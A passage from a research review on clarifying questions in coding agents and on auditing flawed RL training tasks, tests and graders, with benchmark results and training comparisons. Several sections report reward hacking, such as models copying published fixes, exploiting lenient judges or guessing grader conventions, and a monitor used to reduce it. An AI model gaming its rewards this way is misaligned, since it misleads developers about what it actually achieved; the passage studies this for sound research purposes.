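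Users can't always answer, either. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from GitHub issues and had GPT-5 write questions about them. Only about 37% of its questions had an answer in the full issue. If the model must guess whenever the user can't answer, the threshold becomes 1 − *k* / (0.37 × (1 + *w*)). With *w* at 1, asking is worthwhile up to 86% confidence if the penalty for asking, *k*, is 0.1, but only below 32% if it is 0.5.

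### Do coding agents ask?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o play a user who knew the full text. When the prompt required the coding agent to ask questions, all six models solved more tasks than they did from the shortened issue alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue.

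The models asked questions much less often when asking was optional. The researchers gave the agents a mix of full and shortened issues and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the shortened issues. A prompt that called questions critical to success cut this to 18%, and the model then asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt.

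We would expect this from models trained with pass/fail rewards and no user, but the study compared finished models, so it doesn't establish the cause. Memory may also play a part. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 Coder's own knowledge inflated its score when details were missing, and such knowledge wouldn't help with a company's private code.

The two Claude Sonnet models came closest to what a user would want. They read the code first, then asked roughly four questions about things they couldn't learn from it. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to interact, asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

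For *HiL-Bench*, from the data company Scale AI, annotators introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each of a set of coding and database tasks. Reviewers checked that an agent could not find or guess the missing details but could get each one by asking a simulated colleague a specific question. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within three tries 69.1% of the time when the task stated everything, and 9.4% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 dropped from 67.3% to 1.3%. The newer GPT-5.5 managed 32% when it had to ask.

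These drops make the models' questions look worse than they were, because missing one detail is enough to fail a task. GPT-5.5 uncovered 55% of the details in the coding tasks. If it had a 55% chance of uncovering each detail independently, it would uncover every detail in a typical task only about 12% of the time, and it would do so at least once in three tries about 32% of the time.

*SWE-Clar* (October 2026) has an agent interview a simulated client and then build the software without further contact. The acceptance tests require an exact interface that the opening request may omit. The tests are fair because the instructions tell the agent to find out how the client will run the program, and the client will answer if asked. GPT-6 Astra passed every test on 67 of the 100 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 on 63.

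Li and colleagues also quizzed each model on what the client wanted, in a separate run so that the questions couldn't give hints to the model writing the code. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, so it had understood most of the requirements, including some in projects it failed to deliver. The instructions told the models to ask questions, so the results show that current models can interview a client well, but not that they would do so without being told.

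### Training that rewards asking

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask about missing details. Each question earned +0.3 if it targeted a missing detail and −0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of missing details it had uncovered. Solving the task earned nothing, so if four details were missing, a model that uncovered them with four questions would get 2.2, while one that guessed the solution without asking would get 0.

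The model then asked better questions and solved more of the 30 held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and training on coding tasks improved its questions on database tasks. This suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps. But every task in the benchmark had gaps, so the experiment can't show whether the model would avoid unnecessary questions when a request is complete. Even without the final bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of identifying a missing detail, which is a low threshold for interrupting someone.

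The *Asking What Matters* team trained a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, to write questions on behalf of a separate coding agent. Its reward had four parts. Questions scored well if the issue didn't already answer them, if they were specific to the issue, if the user could answer them, and if they sought the kinds of information that had helped agents most in an earlier test, such as error messages. The researchers decided against rewarding solved tasks, because that would require a full agent run for each set of questions and wouldn't show which question had helped. They then tested the model on 250 shortened issues:

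| Who asks | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

The small model recovered three quarters of the performance lost to the missing information. It solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it needed fewer questions. When the researchers left out the score for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of tasks, hardly more than without asking questions.

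A developer may not need to reward questions directly. M R and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to turn incomplete requests into descriptions for an image generator, while a simulated user answered its questions. The reward measured only how many hidden details ended up in the description, so a detail the model guessed correctly counted as much as one it learned by asking. The model still learned to ask better questions, presumably because answers are more reliable than guesses. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

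The same approach might work for code. With a simulated user in the training environment who knew the hidden requirement, an otherwise correct attempt would pass nearly every time if the model asked, and with probability *q* if it guessed. The ordinary test reward would then favour asking, although the developer would still need to limit questions so that the model didn't ask for things it could look up. *SpeakRL* (2025), which uses a language model to judge an assistant's clarifying questions during training, reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations.

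Simulated users are probably more cooperative than real ones, as *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges. On tasks like those in SWE-Gym, they would also need preferences that the original reporter never had. A simulated Slak would have to insist on `"0-0-0"`, but the real Slak only wanted the page to stop crashing and might well have accepted any invalid date.

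## Do repaired tasks and graders train better models?

Models trained on audited tasks usually score a few points higher on new tasks than models trained on unaudited ones. Most of this evidence is about removing tasks whose tests reject correct work. Much less is about adding the missing requirement to the task text, and the evidence for more tolerant graders comes from mathematics and programming contests.

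### Audited and original SWE-Gym tasks

In the most careful comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on different sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks. The original set included 142 tasks whose tests reject correct work. In the filtered set, easier tasks replaced the 77 that were never solved, but most of the misleading updates remained. The audited set contained only tasks that passed the audit, a few of them after repair.

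Easier tasks might train a better model regardless of test quality, so the team matched the audited set to the original in difficulty. Each contained 77 never-solved tasks, and the untrained model passed 49.8% of its attempts on the audited set and 48.3% on the original. The filtered set was easier, with a pass rate of 56.8%. The team trained on each set three times with different random seeds.

They then tested the models on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the second version of SWE-Bench Pro. None of these tasks came from a project in the training sets, and the Pro tasks also involved other programming languages and a different set of tools. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the three runs:

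| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Original tasks after a pass-rate filter | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored on average 2.4 points higher on Verified and 2.7 points higher on Pro than models trained on the original tasks, which didn't help on Pro. Individual runs overlapped on both benchmarks. On Verified, the best original run scored 62.3 and the weakest audited run 61.7. But when each run's gains are averaged over the two benchmarks, every audited run improved more (2.8 to 5.1 points) than every original run (0.4 to 2.3). If the choice of tasks made no difference, all three audited runs would beat all three original runs by chance about one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence that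 the audited tasks train a better model, but three runs of each are too few to estimate the size of the advantage precisely.

The result for the filter is less certain, because one of its three runs fell 5.7 points below the untrained model on Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's 1.4. The audited set stays at least 1.6 points ahead of the filtered set whichever run is left out. The filter therefore did not work as well as the audit, but it may still help a little.

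### The late decline

The scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which the team chose by testing on 100 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Choosing the best checkpoint hides part of the difference between the sets.

On those 100 tasks, models trained on the different sets scored similarly for the first 40 of the 80 training steps. The models trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% at step 30, then fell to 48.0% by step 80, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%. The audited models ended at 53.0% and the filtered ones at 49.3%. The best checkpoints came at steps 20 to 30 for the original tasks and at steps 60 to 70 for the audited ones. A developer who kept the last checkpoint would have seen a 5-point gap between the audited and original models.

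The toy model of two pushes offers one explanation, since flawed tests in that model do more damage as a run goes on. This explanation is also consistent with the filtered models' low final scores, because their training set kept most of the flawed tasks that produce a gradient. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the cause, and scores can also fall late in training on curated tasks.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the 7,500 curated tasks of *Arctic-SWE*. Its score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% at step 250, then fell 8.6 points over the next 200 steps. The model was forgetting tasks that it had mastered and no longer practised. On a sample of those tasks, its average reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The larger Qwen3.5-9B barely forgot such tasks. A late decline in score therefore does not prove that the tests are flawed.

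The developer could not have detected the problem from the training reward either. In the SWE-Gym runs, the reward was 60.6% on the filtered tasks, 57.8% on the audited tasks and 52.1% on the original ones. The filtered tasks were easier, and the reward is calculated from the flawed tests.

### What the audit changed

The original and audited sets share 314 tasks. The audit removed 156 of the 198 original tasks missing from the audited set. Another 30 were missing only because their audit was unfinished, and 11 because the model always solved them after repair. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired text. The gain therefore comes mainly from replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

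The audit could have helped in two ways. The audited set produced fewer updates that favoured a convention, and the model could learn to solve its never-solved tasks. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two effects. The number of gradient-carrying groups doesn't explain the result, since the filtered set had the largest share of them (70.8%, against 65.9% for the audited set) and gained the least.

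The original set was also cleaner than SWE-Gym, because the team had already screened out defective tasks and limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set, far below their share of the pool. Training on the raw collection would probably waste more attempts, so auditing might help more there. But the experiment covers only one small model, one task collection and one short training recipe.

### Stating the missing requirement

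To repair a task, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 add a short list of requirements to the end of the issue. The list was not allowed to contain file paths, private names or the solution. Two AI judges looked for leaks, and the repaired task then went through the whole audit again.

Most repairs failed these checks, and the team kept only 184 of the 588 it attempted. It didn't try to repair another 471 tasks because no change to the text could fix them, for example where a test depended on a private name or on the exact internal calls a program makes. Even with repair available, the collection lost more than 870 tasks from these two groups alone.

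In the direct test of repair described earlier, the untrained model gained an average of 2.1 passes out of eight, and the moto task about a nonexistent permission went from zero passes to seven.

The repair lets a task that gave no training signal provide one. If seven in eight attempts pass, a group of eight has a 66% chance of containing both passes and failures, and the failures should now mostly reflect faults in the code. But the test involved no training. It shows that correct work can earn the reward once the requirement is stated. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether training on repaired tasks produces a better model than training on replacements.

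Liu and colleagues used repair more heavily, rewriting the issues of 1,233 of their 7,500 curated tasks. One task comes from Cookiecutter, a tool that generates new software projects from templates. In the original issue, a user complained that the tool deletes files that existed before the run if a hook (a custom script run during generation) fails. Two of the task's three tests require the same protection when generation stops because a variable is undefined. A patch that did exactly what the user asked passed only one test and received no reward. Liu and colleagues rewrote the issue to request that the tool keep existing files whenever generation stops early.

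They discarded a task, instead of rewriting its issue, if its test demanded the original author's implementation. In the Azure example, stating that `usage()` must return a string would have turned a request to fix the help text into an instruction to copy one particular design. This seems a good rule, because stating an arbitrary requirement makes the reward fair but still has the model practice something no user wants.

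### Larger training sets

Liu and colleagues compared training on their curated tasks with training on mostly rejected ones. The model trained on the curated tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five points they checked. This comparison, like most in the paper, relies on single runs.

It also compares good tasks with mostly bad ones, whereas the original SWE-Gym set was a mixture, so the two experiments can't be expected to give the same gain. About half of the tasks the audit rejected had tests that accept wrong patches, and about 30% had tests that reject correct ones. The result supports auditing in general but can't show how much of the benefit came from removing wrong rejections.

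The scores of the finished models are less encouraging. The team had earlier trained the same 4B model on unaudited tasks from R2E-Gym alone, one of the three collections that they later curated:

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, first version | SWE-Bench Pro, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 47.4 | 25.0 | 37.9 |
| Unaudited R2E-Gym tasks | 62.0 | 38.3 | 60.5 |
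| Curated tasks from three collections | 65.0 | 38.3 | 59.7 |

The curated tasks added 3 points on Verified, which the team also used to choose checkpoints, and none on Pro. This isn't a clean test of curation, because the two runs differ in some training settings as well as in data, and R2E-Gym had the lowest rate of unstated requirements among the three collections. The results do suggest that a good training recipe can matter more than an audit, since the recipe gained 14.6 points on Verified with unaudited tasks.

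In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained an internal model with and without using its AI judge to filter out faulty tasks. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team published these results as training curves without exact scores. The pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in *Arctic-SWE*, while the SWE-Gym audit helped about equally on both benchmarks tested. These experiments need to be repeated with more seeds before anyone can say with confidence where an audit helps most.

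Tests that accept wrong patches may matter at least as much. Liu and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks whose original tests were too loose, one copy with those tests and the other with stricter ones. The second copy scored 59.1% on Verified by step 200, while the first copy's best score through step 350 was 55.5%. The AI agent that wrote the stricter tests was told not to check private helper functions or the original author's wording, since that would have introduced new unstated conventions.

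Zhang and colleagues tried something similar and saw no clear change. Adding tests to 143 of the 512 audited tasks left the score on Verified at 62.6 and raised the score on Pro from 56.2 to 57.3, well within the variation between runs. But the new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. The *Arctic-SWE* experiment covered many more tasks, all with loose tests.

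### Tasks written with explicit requirements

Another approach is to write new tasks that state everything the tests check. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used 1,700 tasks that experts had written for their company, Surge AI. The 1,000 tasks set in existing software projects list edge cases, exact interfaces, output formats and behaviour that must not change. The other 700 require producing a result in a command-line terminal.

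After one pass of training on the tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code, a very large open model, scored higher on all six benchmarks tested. Its score rose from 60.1 to 64.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0 to 43.4 on DeepSWE. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 projects that take many hours, it solved five, up from one.

These gains are substantial, but they don't show that explicit requirements caused them, because Mehta and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on the same tasks with the requirements left out. Expert authorship, the choice of tasks and ordinary practice could all have contributed. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it built the tasks.

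One of their examples does show what a fair check can teach. A task for the web framework FastAPI had 20 numbered requirements, one of which asked for two functions to be methods of a particular object. The untrained model wrote both functions but put them in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed every test. The request specified where the functions belonged, so a lower reward for misplacing them taught the model to follow the request. With `get_annotation` in Pylint, the same kind of test rejects a model that had no way to know what the test required.

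Training also replaced the usual pass/fail reward with the fraction of new checks passed, or zero if the model broke existing behaviour. In principle, this softens the effect of an unstated convention. Suppose one of 12 checks requires a detail the task doesn't mention. If all eight attempts miss it, each loses the same 1/12, so the loss cancels out when the attempts are compared with each other. The model can still learn from the other 11 checks, whereas a pass/fail grader would have failed all eight attempts and left it nothing to learn from.

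Even with partial credit, training still favors attempts that guess the convention. If all eight attempts are otherwise correct and one guesses the detail, that attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 11/12. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the lucky attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as with pass/fail rewards. Partial credit also can't help if a missing name stops the whole test file from running, as happens in the Pylint task.

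### More tolerant graders in mathematics

A developer can also change the grader instead of the task. This is best documented in mathematics, where rule-based checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as an interval written as an inequality. In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), two language models rechecked 226,000 answers that one widely used checker had rejected. Both models marked 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake.

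These wrong rejections did not become less common during training. On average, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of attempts, and by the end it had done so at least once on roughly half of the training problems. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, most models soon learned to avoid the format that the grader rejected, probably because those graders enforced a single rule. This checker failed in many unrelated ways, so no single habit would have avoided its errors.

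TinyV is a small language model that gives a second opinion only on answers that the checker rejects, which adds about 6% to the cost of training. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 problems prone to wrong rejections, with and without TinyV. The table shows their final accuracy:

| Model and grader | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, checker only | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
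| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, checker only | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

Only HardVerify-Math shows a large gain for both models. Xu and colleagues built that benchmark from questions whose answers are hard to check, so it overrepresents the fault that TinyV corrects. Scores on the other three benchmarks mostly change by about a point or less in either direction. Those scores may understate the benefit, because a rule-based checker graded them too and would again reject correct answers in unusual forms.

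The team also trained both models on a different set of 5,000 problems whose answers were easy to check, which is roughly the mathematical equivalent of removing flawed tasks. This gave both models their lowest scores on HardVerify-Math (53.0 and 55.8) and was also worst on average over the four benchmarks. Training only on problems a simple checker can grade may prepare a model poorly for other problems, though the two problem sets also differ in other ways.

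The original tests for CodeContests, a public collection of programming contest problems, have similar faults. They rejected nearly all correct programs on more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems checked in *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Some test inputs broke the problem's own rules, and some tests accepted only one of several valid answers. The team generated new tests and wrote programs that accept any valid answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the best of the resulting problems solved 81.2% of medium problems on a separate benchmark, compared with 78.6% when trained with the original tests. The gain on easy and hard problems was about a percentage point or less.

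In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 contest problems, using either an older set of tests or their own to grade solutions. The share of evaluation problems solved on a single attempt fell from 38.5% before training to 37.0% with the older tests, and rose to 39.4% with the new ones. But the new tests both accept more correct programs and reject more wrong ones, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The *CodeContests+* experiment has the same limitation.

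Tolerant graders are easier to build in these fields because the problem statement determines which answers are correct. A program can check whether a proposed ordering of a list meets the stated conditions, but not whether a warning has the right wording if the issue doesn't give any. A grader that accepted every sensible warning would need a judge to decide what is sensible, and models can learn to exploit lenient judges. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the test in only one of their released tasks and changed the task text in the others. None of the studies cited here trained a coding model on software issues with tests loosened to accept other correct fixes.

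### Does repair change the model's habits?

None of the studies cited here measured hedging, house style or reward-seeking after repair. They report how many tasks the models solve, which is weak evidence about these habits because a patch with a needless second function name usually passes the same tests as one without it.

*The Verification Horizon* comes closest by measuring reward hacking, such as copying the published fix from the internet. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved without hacking rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The Qwen Team introduced its task filter together with a monitor that tracks how the model reaches its solution. The monitor targets hacking directly and probably accounts for most of the drop in hacking.

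Mehta and colleagues compared transcripts from before and after training. They report that the trained model checks its work against the request, not just against its own implementation as it had before training. This is roughly the opposite of the early stopping that Fu describes. But they focused on tasks that only the trained model had solved, where good behaviour is most likely, and did not report how often these habits occurred.

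The held-out scores could even hide a benefit of training on the audited tasks. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro also have unstated requirements, and a model that had learned to guess such requirements from the original tasks would score higher on them. Zhang and colleagues assume that errors in the benchmarks affect all their training sets equally, which would be false in that case.
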